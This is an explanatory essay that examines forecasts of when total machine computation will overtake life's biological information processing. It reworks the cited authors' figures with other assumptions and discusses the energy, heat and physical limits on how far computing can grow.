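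Disks like today's could not reach the DNA total at any growth rate. The 6.6 × 10^23 disks of 20 terabytes needed, at about 0.7 kilograms each, would weigh six times as much as the Moon. The DNA itself weighs about 50 billion tonnes, ten billion times less. A forecast that storage will catch up therefore depends mostly on people learning to store data far more densely, and the growth rate of disk sales is weak evidence of whether they will.

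### Communication

Lingam and colleagues compare 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second for microbes with 3.8 × 10^14 for the internet in 2017. The microbial rate is 4.5 billion times higher, a gap of 32 doublings. At 26% growth a year, the internet would close that gap in 96 years, in 2113.

The 26% was a forecast by the network company Cisco for 2017 to 2022. Lingam and colleagues published in 2023, after that period had ended, but they used the forecast instead of measured traffic and extended it from five years to 96. They defend it by noting that it agrees well with the 28% that Hilbert and López measured for telecommunication between 1986 and 2007. But the 28% is an average over very uneven growth, so the table also includes the slowest and fastest periods.

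| Growth in traffic per year | Years from 2017 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (measured for 2000 to 2007) | 47 | 2064 |
| 32% | 80 | 2097 |
| 28% (measured for 1986 to 2007) | 90 | 2107 |
| **26% (as published)** | **96** | **2113** |
| 20% | 122 | 2139 |
| 15% | 159 | 2176 |
| 10% | 233 | 2250 |
| 6% (measured for 1986 to 1993) | 381 | 2398 |

A drop in the growth rate moves the crossover date more than an equal rise does. Raising the rate from 26% to 32% makes the date 16 years earlier, while lowering it to 20% makes the date 26 years later. A forecaster who thinks growth is equally likely to be a little faster or a little slower than 26% should therefore expect a later average date than the 26% rate gives. Lingam and colleagues warn that, over several decades, new technology could raise the rate and disasters that destroy infrastructure could lower it.

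Lingam and colleagues also find it intriguing that their wait for communication is close to the roughly 100 years that Gillings and colleagues give for storage. The similarity is a coincidence, so it is not evidence that either estimate is right. Storage needs 51 doublings at just over two years each, while communication needs 32 at three years each. If storage grew at the 26% a year that Lingam and colleagues assume for traffic, it would take 154 years to match DNA instead of 110.

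### Kurian's 160 years

Kurian assumes 10^10 computers that each perform 10^18 operations per second for 10^8 seconds, or about three years. This comes to 10^36 operations, roughly the total computers would have performed to date if their capacity had doubled every two years. Life's total is 10^60, so computers need 80 doublings to match it.

The method for the machine total comes from Lloyd's 2002 paper *Computational capacity of the universe*. Lloyd multiplied 10^9 computers by 10^9 clock cycles per second, 10^5 logical operations per cycle and 10^8 seconds to get 10^31 operations, which he described as an overestimate. He wanted to show how little computers had done compared with the 10^120 operations that the universe could have performed, so it was safer to overestimate. Even a machine total a million times larger would have been 83 orders of magnitude below the universe's.

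The same caution has the opposite effect in a forecast because, with a two-year doubling time, doubling the estimate of the machine total moves the crossover two years earlier. Lloyd's machines were also ordinary computers running at a gigahertz, whereas Kurian's are ten billion supercomputers, more than one for every person on Earth.

The two totals don't fit Kurian's growth rate either. Going from 10^31 in 2002 to 10^36 in 2025 takes 16.6 doublings, or one every 17 months. At one doubling every two years, Lloyd's total would have reached only about 3 × 10^34 by 2025. This shows that Kurian's starting point and growth rate are based on different accounts of how computing has developed. Because neither total is a measurement, the calculation doesn't show that computing actually doubles every 17 months.

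The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except in the last row, computing doubles every two years.

| Change to Kurian's calculation | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 160 |
| Life's total from his inputs, without rounding up to 10^60 | 76 | 152 |
| Machines perform 10^21 operations per second, as Lloyd and Reilly estimate | 103 | 206 |
| Machines perform 2 × 10^22 per second, the capacity of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 99 | 197 |
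| Life has performed 10^50 to 10^52 operations, as Lloyd and Reilly estimate | 47 to 53 | 93 to 106 |
| Current rates in place of running totals | 43 | 86 |
| Only nerve cells count, at 10^25 operations per second for the age of the Earth | 20 | 41 |
| Only nerve cells count, with a total of 10^40 | 13 | 27 |
| Computing doubles every nine months | 80 | 60 |

Kurian gives his uncertainty as about 3%, which would extend 160 years to 165. That margin covers dropped numerical factors and uncertainty about the age of the universe, but not the machine total, what counts as an operation or the doubling time. In the table, changes to those shift the answer by 37 to 133 years.

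The two rows for nerve cells show an inconsistency in Kurian's paper. He writes that his 160 years is about four times as long as computers would need to match nerve cells alone, which implies 40 years. Multiplying his rate for nerve cells by the age of the Earth gives 10^42 operations, which produces about 40 years. But elsewhere he gives the total for nerve cells as 10^40, which produces 27. His figures also imply that machines overtook the world's nervous systems about 20 years ago, since he has computers performing 10^28 operations per second and all nerve cells 10^25.

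As a rough check on their much lower figure for machines, 10^21 operations per second, Lloyd and Reilly multiply the 10^11 watts that computers use by 10^10 operations per second per watt. That efficiency is out of date for AI hardware. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts, which is about 140 times as many per watt. This is one reason to prefer the higher figure of 2 × 10^22.

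Kurian's totals are too high for both life and machines, so his largest errors partly cancel. Using Lloyd and Reilly's total for life and the capacity of AI chips for machines gives 65 to 72 doublings, or 131 to 144 years at his two-year rate. That is not far from his answer, although the two inputs have changed by factors of at least a hundred million and half a million. With a nine-month doubling time, the wait would be 49 to 54 years.

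### Neven's law and the 14-year forecast

Kurian's second forecast is for quantum computers. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both, and n qubits together can be in a combination of all 2^n strings of n bits. An ordinary computer that simulates them may have to store 2^n complex numbers, so each added qubit doubles the memory it needs. By Kurian's calculation, simulating 27 qubits takes about a gigabyte and simulating 37 takes a terabyte.

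This doubling is half of Neven's law, which Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing laboratory, put forward in 2019. Scientific American's *A New “Law” Suggests Quantum Supremacy Could Happen This Year* describes its origin. In December 2018, Google's researchers used a laptop to reproduce a calculation by their best quantum chip. In January, they needed a powerful desktop computer to reproduce the same test run on an improved chip. By February, no computer in the building was powerful enough, so they had to borrow time on Google's servers and run jobs on a million processors.

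Neven explained this as one exponential inside another. Quantum chips were improving exponentially, and the work of simulating a chip grows exponentially with its size. If the number of usable qubits doubles at regular intervals, the work of simulating them goes from 2^10 to 2^20 to 2^40, so each step squares the previous number instead of doubling it.

Several experts were more careful about what the law covers. In *Quanta of Solace*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson states it as a conjecture about how hard it is to simulate the best quantum computer on a fixed classical one. But classical computers and their algorithms also improve. Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, told Quanta Magazine that he found it hard to call the progress doubly exponential after considering improvements on both sides. Three months of experience with one laboratory's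 chips is also very little evidence for a law. Google's best-known processors had 53 qubits in 2019 and 105 in 2024, a doubling in about five years, though their error rates also fell.

Kurian applies the law to something else, the number of operations that quantum computers perform. He assumes 10^4 quantum computers that each perform 10^12 operations per second for 10^8 seconds, or 10^24 operations in total. After S periods of two years, he multiplies this by 2^(2^S). Setting the result equal to life's total gives

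10^24 × 2^(2^S) = 10^60

The growth factor must be 10^36. Taking the base-2 logarithm once gives 2^S = 119.6, and taking it again gives S = 6.9, so the wait is 14 years.

| Years | Growth factor | Total operations | Passed in the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2 × 10^25 | – |
| 8 | 65,536 | 7 × 10^28 | – |
| 10 | 4 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^33 | – |
| 12 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^43 | All nerve cells in the Earth's history (10^40) |
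| 14 | 3 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^62 | All life in the Earth's history (10^60) |
| 16 | 10^77 | 10^101 | – |
| 18 | 10^154 | 10^178 | The observable universe (10^120) |

Kurian counts the years to the crossover from the point when quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones while reliably correcting their own errors, which he supposes will happen in less than 20 years. Error correction takes many physical qubits. By his formula, the most advanced demonstration he describes uses 97 of them to make one dependable qubit, and reducing that qubit's error rate to one in a million would take 1,457.

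The central mistake is to treat the number of steps needed to simulate a machine as the number of operations the machine performs. A 50-qubit quantum computer may perform only a few hundred operations, even if an ordinary computer would need trillions of steps to simulate them. Kurian counts life's operations as physical events (emissions of light), not as the steps an ordinary computer would need to simulate them. If he counted quantum computers' operations the same way, and their number doubled every two years, going from 10^24 to 10^60 would take about 120 doublings, or 239 years.

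The growth rule also contradicts Kurian's own assumptions. He calculates that quantum computers overtake the universe three years after they overtake life. But the figure for the universe, 10^120 operations, is the most that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, and the computers are a minute part of that matter. By the Margolus-Levitin limit, which Kurian uses throughout his paper, the Earth's entire mass turned into energy could perform at most 2 × 10^83 operations in two years. His quantum computers would pass that after about 15 years, little more than a year after they pass life.

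Nearly all the growth needed for the crossover comes at the end of the 14 years. Between the twelfth and fourteenth years, the number of operations has to grow about 10^19-fold, more than computing has grown since people did sums by hand. Growth would then have to stop suddenly. Nothing in the formula makes this impossible, but anyone who accepts the crossover has to accept both the jump and the stop.

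This forecast barely depends on the starting total, which is a reason to distrust it. Kurian presents that insensitivity as a strength, noting that the 17-year figure for the universe stays the same to within a year even if the starting total is wrong by 30 orders of magnitude. If quantum computers had performed exactly one operation instead of 10^24, the forecast would still have them matching four billion years of life in about 15 years and the whole universe in about 17. The dates therefore come almost entirely from the assumed growth law, and the evidence for that law describes a different quantity.

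Kurian calls Neven's law a gross approximation and says that machines will not meet these dates in practice. The 14-year figure is best read as an illustration of doubly exponential growth, not as the optimistic end of a range that extends to 160 years.

### Laughlin's 50,000-fold gap

In *the singularity*, Laughlin estimates 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second for DNA copying and 6 × 10^24 for all computers in mid-2025. Life is ahead by a factor of 50,000, or 15.6 doublings. He remarks that computers are unlikely to stay this far behind for long. The time they take to catch up depends on how fast their total computation grows.

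| Growth assumption | Years from mid-2025 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, which Laughlin quotes from a chart of AI computation | 7 | 2032 |
| Doubling every seven months | 9 | 2034 |
| Doubling every nine months | 12 | 2037 |
| 2.3-fold a year | 13 | 2038 |
| Doubling every two years | 31 | 2056 |

The fivefold rate probably describes the computation used to train individual AI models, which has grown partly because developers devote more of their chips to each one. It is the wrong rate for the total computing power of all the world's computers. The 2.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown since 2019. It covers only one company's chips, but over a longer period than the seven-month estimate, which begins in 2022 and includes the surge after ChatGPT appeared.

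Laughlin's comparison counts only the DNA copying that cells do, and its inputs favour machines. Halving his speed for the H100 and raising his figure for DNA copying tenfold, to allow for the DNA in microbes, delays the crossover by 4.3 doublings. That is two and a half years if the doubling time is seven months, or nearly nine if it is two years.

Even with those corrections, his figures give a crossover between about 2037 and 2065. The crossover is early mainly because his estimate of life's activity is modest, and the fast growth rate makes it earlier still.

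### Every estimate against one machine total

A fair comparison of the biological estimates needs the same machine figure and starting date for all of them. AI chips and personal devices together should be able to perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, in 16-bit arithmetic, at the end of 2026. (Computing is running ahead of at least one forecast. Lingam and colleagues cite a report by the Chinese technology company Huawei that expected about 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. If AI chips keep growing 2.6-fold a year, the world will pass that in 2027.)

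The table divides each biological rate by 6 × 10^22 and shows the wait from the end of 2026 at the two doubling times that forecasters most often use. With the nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI now reports, the waits are about 30% longer than in the seven-month column.

| Biological estimate | What one operation is | Operations per second | Doublings | Years, doubling every seven months | Years, doubling every two years |
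|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between microbes (Lingam and colleagues) | A bit passed between two cells | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| All nerve cells (Kurian) | A neuron firing, at top speed | 2 × 10^25 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| DNA replication (Kempes and colleagues) | A letter copied | 2.5 × 10^29 | 22 | 13 | 44 |
| DNA replication (Laughlin) | A bit operation | 3 × 10^29 | 22 | 13 | 45 |
| Protein-building (Kempes and colleagues) | An amino acid added | 2 × 10^30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
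| Transcription, scaled to actual growth | A letter transcribed | 10^30 to 10^32 | 24 to 31 | 14 to 18 | 48 to 61 |
| All life's chemistry, with 1 to 10% of energy going into bio-ops | A molecular change | 6 × 10^30 to 6 × 10^33 | 27 to 37 | 16 to 21 | 53 to 73 |
| All life's chemistry (Lloyd and Reilly) | A molecular change | 10^33 to 10^35 | 34 to 41 | 20 to 24 | 68 to 81 |
| Transcription (Landenmark and colleagues) | A letter transcribed, one enzyme per base pair | 1.6 × 10^39 | 55 | 32 | 109 |
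| Protein fibres (Kurian) | An emission of light | 10^41 | 61 | 35 | 121 |

The last two rows describe rates that the planet could not power. Measurements of single cells support a much lower figure for transcription. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* compares the roughly 10^-11 watts that a microbe would need to transcribe its whole genome at once with the 1.5 × 10^-20 to 2.2 × 10^-18 watts that microbes use where energy is scarce. The cells fall short by a factor of 4.5 million to 670 million. Dividing Landenmark and colleagues' rate by those factors leaves 2 × 10^30 to 4 × 10^32 letters per second. The calculation assumes that all life runs on this little power and spends all of it on transcription, but the result is close to the table's range based on counting enzymes.

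The estimates in the first two rows are possible but narrow, since they leave out everything that happens inside most cells. Under the remaining estimates, machine computing would have to double between 22 and 41 times to reach the crossover. That would happen between about 2040 and 2050 at the seven-month rate, and between about 2071 and 2108 at the two-year rate. These ranges don't overlap, even though the biological estimates behind each range span a factor of 400,000.

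None of these dates comes from a like-for-like comparison, because the table divides letters, amino acids, bits and chemical changes by floating-point operations. The effect is clearest in Laughlin's row, where converting the machine total into bit operations too, at 100 for each FLOP, cuts the gap from 22 doublings to 16 and the wait, at two years per doubling, from 45 years to 31. Most of the other rows have no agreed conversion, so their order partly reflects how small an event each researcher chose to count.

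## Energy ceilings on the growth of computing

Machines can reach the totals in these forecasts only if they have enough power. At the Landauer limit, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 6 × 10^37 operations per second, fewer than the two highest estimates of life's rate. The world's electricity supply limits computing much more tightly. If AI computing kept doubling every seven months, it would need all of today's electricity by about 2031, three years before the same growth rate would close Laughlin's gap between machines and life.

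### What sunlight could power

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 5.5 million exajoules a year, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Erasing one bit at 300 K (27°C) takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, which gives

1.7 × 10^17 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 6 × 10^37 erasures per second

If each operation erases one bit, matching Landenmark and colleagues' 1.6 × 10^39 operations per second would take 27 times all this sunlight, and matching Kurian's 10^41 would take about 1,700 times. Another energy source, such as hydrogen fusion, would not help, because that much heat would raise the Earth's surface far above the boiling point of water. Matching Lloyd and Reilly's 10^33 to 10^35 would take 2.9 to 290 terawatts (a terawatt is 10^12 watts). People now use about 20 terawatts in total.

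One erasure per operation is a low estimate. A 16-bit multiplication turns 32 bits of input into 16 bits of output, so it loses about 16 bits unless the computer keeps the inputs. Real chips lose more because most of their gates discard information at every step. The chips also use far more energy per erasure than the minimum.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much more energy-efficient chips like today's could become. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them, and found that leakage would probably be negligible. Wires are hard to improve. The charge needed per volt for each centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, although transistors shrank a great deal. Their central estimate is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency doubles every 2.4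 years, chips would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s. A 4-bit operation would then still use about 74,000 times the energy needed to erase one bit at the Landauer limit.

The table shows how many operations per second two power supplies could support. World electricity averaged about 3.7 terawatts in 2025.

| Efficiency | Operations per joule | All the world's electricity | All the Earth's sunlight |
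|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres at the end of 2025 (16-bit FLOP) | 7 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^29 |
| Ho and colleagues' limit, chips only (16-bit FLOP) | 3 × 10^14 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Landauer limit, 16 bits erased per operation | 2 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^36 |
| Landauer limit, one bit erased per operation | 3.5 × 10^20 | 10^33 | 6 × 10^37 |

Chips like today's could therefore never perform 10^33 FLOP/s on Earth, even with all its sunlight, unless Ho and colleagues' central estimate is at least 20 times too low. But Lloyd and Reilly count the switching of a transistor as one operation, and that is a much easier target. Ho and colleagues put the least energy for a switch at between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. At those energies, 10^33 switches per second would take 30 to 1,000 terawatts, and 10^35 would take up to about 60% of the sunlight. (Machines that took 60% of the sunlight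 would deprive plants of most of theirs, so they would catch up with life partly by destroying it.)

### When AI would need all the world's electricity

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which it estimates was 1.5% of the world's total. The world therefore used about 32,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.7 terawatts.

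The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 draw a little over 10 gigawatts at full power. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre, and gets about 30 gigawatts. World electricity is 123 times that, so the 30 gigawatts would have to double about seven times to match it.

Power demand grows more slowly than computing because chips become more efficient. Computing that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. The efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved 1.34-fold a year, so power demand grows about 2.45-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in the largest data centres, where the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten.

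| Growth assumption | Growth in power per year | Demand equals today's world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing doubles every seven months | 2.45-fold | 2031 |
| Power doubles every ten months, as at the largest sites | 2.3-fold | 2031 |
| Power doubles every year | 2-fold | 2032 |
| Computing doubles every nine months | 1.9-fold | 2033 |
| AI data centres' electricity grows as it did in 2025 | 1.5-fold | 2037 |
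| It triples every five years, as the IEA projects to 2030 | 1.25-fold | 2047 |

The starting figure matters little at the faster rates. Starting from 10 gigawatts, which counts only the chips, moves the first date to 2032. Growth in the electricity supply also makes little difference. If supply grows 2.9% a year, as Nachtrieb and Smith report for recent years, the first date moves by two months and the last by about three years.

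At the seven-month rate, Laughlin's gap would close in nine years. Machines would then perform 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second, or 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. If efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, they would need about 360 terawatts, nearly a hundred times today's electricity supply and 18 times all the energy people use.

Even if chips improved to the efficiency limit given by Ho and colleagues, the chips alone would need 10 terawatts to reach the crossover in Laughlin's figures, nearly three times today's electricity supply. The crossover therefore requires a much larger energy supply or a different kind of chip, whatever the doubling time. If data centres keep needing 2.5 times the power of their chips, computing on chips like today's can double only about 14 times from its level at the end of 2025 before it uses all of the current electricity supply. At one doubling every two years,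 that would happen in the mid-2050s.

The IEA expects much slower growth. It projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and about 3% of the world's electricity. At the seven-month rate, AI alone would need about 2,600 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The IEA also expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Combined with the 1.34-fold yearly gain in efficiency, that would allow computing to grow 13-fold, doubling every 16 months.

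The IEA bases this on existing shortages. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Companies can build their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection, but to supply a data centre reliably they have to build 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is more optimistic about supply. He points out that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. On current trends, he writes, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the 120 gigawatts that all American industry averaged in 2025. Supplying 100 gigawatts may well be achievable, but the seven-month rate requires 26 times that much worldwide by 2030,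 which is implausible even if companies can afford it.

The IEA also reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. That rate does not belong in the calculation above, because much of the gain comes from software that does the same task with fewer operations, and a crossover forecast counts operations. Lower energy use per task has also encouraged more demanding tasks, such as generating video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

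### The 2040 warning

Forecasts that computing will run out of energy date back to at least 2015, when two American industry bodies, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, published *Rebooting the IT Revolution*. The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing* quotes the report's conclusion that "computing will not be sustainable by 2040", because computers would need more energy than the world produces.

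According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?*, the report multiplied the expected number of bit operations by the energy a whole system uses for each one, including its memory and connections. The 2040 date came from a benchmark line, which ZME Science describes as the power requirements of systems at the time. The date was therefore a warning about what would happen if efficiency stopped improving, and the report used it to call for better designs.

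So far, computing is nowhere near that path. Data centres used 1.7 exajoules in 2025, about 0.3% of the 633 exajoules that Nachtrieb and Smith give for world energy production. To reach 633 exajoules by 2040, their consumption would have to grow 48% a year. It grew 17% in 2025, and at that rate data centres would use about 18 exajoules (5,100 terawatt-hours) in 2040, or 3% of today's world energy production. Phones and PCs add to the total, but Lloyd and Reilly's figure for all computers, 10^11 watts, is only half a percent of world energy use.

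Other estimates of data-centre demand are higher. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's 485 terawatt-hours with the Energy Institute's 788, which includes cryptocurrency mining. The two figures differ by less than one doubling.

Computing's electricity use may not keep growing as slowly as it did in the 2010s, though. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that growth was slow then because companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres. AI companies already use such data centres, so they can't make the same saving. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% from 2024 to 2025, slightly faster than it would need to grow for the 2040 warning to come true. But it started from a smaller base, so it would take longer to reach the level in the warning.

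### A century, or a few decades

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper in which Laughlin, the astronomer Fred Adams and two colleagues made a longer forecast. They calculated that computers used 2 × 10^-7 of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, and that in about a century computing would need more than all of that energy. They called this a computational energy crisis.

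A five-million-fold increase in a century takes 22 doublings, or growth of about 17% a year. Total data centre demand grew at just that rate in 2025, so the forecast is still a fair extrapolation of it. The date is much earlier for AI alone. If its power use doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach the Earth's entire supply of sunlight in about 2048. By 2024 Laughlin had shortened his own estimate, writing in *reversible* that, by simple extrapolation, computing would use up all the sunlight "within decades".

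The gap between life and machines narrowed over the same period. The working paper put life ahead by a factor of about a million, and Laughlin's 2025 post put it ahead by a factor of 50,000. Both figures are rough, but they imply that the gap halved a little over four times in about four and a half years.

Some readers of the Centauri Dreams article doubted that demand would grow for so long. One compared the forecast to a nineteenth-century economist advising the government to train more blacksmiths because the trend in transport implied a huge need for horseshoes. This is a good objection, because an energy ceiling gives only the latest date by which growth must stop, and growth may stop much earlier because nobody wants more computing at the price.

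Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a limit set by heat. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. A body's radiation increases with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the extra power D that would raise the planet from temperature T₀ to T is

D = P × [(T/T₀)^4 − 1]

where P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10^17 watts. They find that energy use growing 15% a year would bring the surface to boiling point in 67 years.

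That date is too early for AI. Their 15% growth rate is for AI's electricity use, but they apply it to all 633 exajoules of the world's energy use. Starting from the 1.7 exajoules that data centres use would add 39 years. But boiling is far too high a threshold because, as *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out, the Earth would become uninhabitable long before then.

With T₀ at 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates, the same equation gives about 1,900 terawatts for one degree of warming, ignoring climate feedbacks. That is some 500 times today's electricity supply. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will limit AI more than data or capital in the coming decades. But computing's power use would have to reach today's entire electricity supply and then double nine times before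 its heat warmed the planet by a degree, so the difficulty of building power plants will probably limit computing first.

### The limits of matter and the universe

Other physicists have calculated how long Moore's law could continue if engineers solved every practical problem. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) describes a hypothetical one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turns all its mass into energy. The Margolus-Levitin limit would allow it to perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd calculated that existing computers were 40 orders of magnitude slower and would need 250 years of Moore's law to reach this speed. That is 133 doublings, or one every 23 months.

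Lloyd considered such a long extrapolation highly unlikely to hold, and his heat estimates show why. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, removing the errors would require the laptop to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. He also estimated that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10^40 operations per second. Ten kilograms would match Kurian's figure for all life on Earth, so the obstacle to reaching that target is not a shortage of matter.

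*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) sets a limit on how much information any civilization could ever process. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter is moving permanently out of reach. They calculated that a civilization could collect at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules in one place. The accelerating expansion also produces a faint radiation that sets a minimum temperature, below which a computer would need constant refrigeration. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

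They concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show the calculation, but 600 years matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, the number needed to reach the limit from a single bit. Lloyd estimated that computers had performed 10^31 operations by 2002, and starting from that total leaves 296 doublings, or about 440 years. Neither limit affects a crossover forecast, since even Kurian's comparison of running totals needs only 80 doublings.

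### Computing without erasing

Lloyd explains why erasing a bit must produce heat. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere else. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

A reversible computer avoids this by never discarding information. For example, a Toffoli gate can replace an AND gate. It has three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and running the outputs through the gate again restores the original inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps alone.

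aleph.se's *Energy requirements of the singularity*, a post by the futurist Anders Sandberg, notes that even a reversible computer has to erase bits that flip by accident and clear new memory before using it. The sunlight calculation therefore limits the computer's error rate. To perform 10^41 operations per second with 6 × 10^37 erasures, it could erase at most one bit per 1,700 operations. Physics does not rule that out, so Kurian's total is impossible only for computers that erase information as they work.

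The practical difficulty with reversible circuits is that they must run slowly to save energy. They recover energy by charging and discharging their wires gradually, and the energy they lose per operation is roughly proportional to their speed. Cutting that loss tenfold therefore means running about ten times slower, so doing the same work in the same time takes about ten times as many circuits.

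Slowing chips to save energy currently costs far more than it saves. Ho and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100 and calculate that running it for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. Slowing the chip tenfold would save at most $2,700 but require nine more chips to do the same work, costing $270,000. The trade-off improves as hardware gets cheaper relative to electricity. Laughlin estimated in *reversible* that, at the rate of change in 2024, electricity would cost more than hardware in about eight years.

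Reversible computing is still experimental. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested a prototype that recovers some of the energy in its circuits, but all the AI chips in Epoch AI's count are ordinary irreversible ones. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because they would require substantial changes to the hardware.

### Colder computers and computers in space

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 4 K takes 75 times less energy than at 300 K. But on Earth, a refrigerator has to keep the computer cold. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives the largest share of a facility's power that can go to computing, ignoring electrical losses, as

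COP / (1 + COP)

where COP, the coefficient of performance, is the heat a refrigerator removes per joule of electricity. Physics limits this to T/(300 − T) for a computer at temperature T in a room at 300 K, which makes the share for computing T/300. At 4 K that is one part in 75, exactly cancelling the saving. Refrigeration therefore can't raise the number of erasures that a given power supply supports. It could still help real chips, which operate far above the limit, because transistors can work at lower voltages when they are cold. Superconducting circuits save energy too, but computers built from them remain in the laboratory.

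Space is cold, so a computer there can lose heat without a refrigerator. But it can lose heat only by radiation, and a surface at 30 K radiates 10,000 times less per square metre than one at 300 K. The energy needed for each erasure falls only tenfold, so the colder computer needs a thousand times the radiator area to compute at the same rate.

*The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* calculates a limit of 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second for a computer that uses the Sun's whole output and runs at about 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation of space. The post's author later called this a lower bound, because reversible computing can get around the Landauer limit. But the figure is too high for ordinary, irreversible computing. A radiator at the same temperature as its surroundings absorbs as much heat as it gives off, so the computer would have to run warmer.

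The stronger reason to compute in space is that far more sunlight is available there. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so using all the Sun's light would raise the energy ceiling by 31 doublings. Even at 300 K and one erasure per operation, Kurian's 10^41 would take less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

Existing projects are tiny by comparison. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to launch two test satellites by early 2027. A gigawatt of computing in orbit would need about 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels at 22% efficiency and just over one square kilometre of two-sided radiator at 300 K. Matching the world's present electricity supply would take about 12,000 square kilometres of panels, an area slightly larger than Jamaica.

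## How earlier trend extrapolations turned out

Nobody can yet check a crossover date in the 22nd century, but researchers have checked older forecasts that used the same method. Extending a trend in the cost of a technology works fairly well for ten or twenty years, and researchers can predict the likely size of the error. Some longer forecasts have failed completely. In 1960, three researchers extended two thousand years of population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

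### Tests on dozens of technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, to test six rules for predicting costs. The figures for each technology covered 10 to 39 years. The rules were tested by hindcasting, which means giving a rule only the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

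Of the rules tested, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Under Moore's law, in its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. A more complicated rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules.

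Errors also grew with time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the extra ten years widened the range from 4-fold to 27-fold.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because production of most technologies grew exponentially. If production doubles at regular intervals, costs that fall steadily with each doubling also fall steadily over time. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

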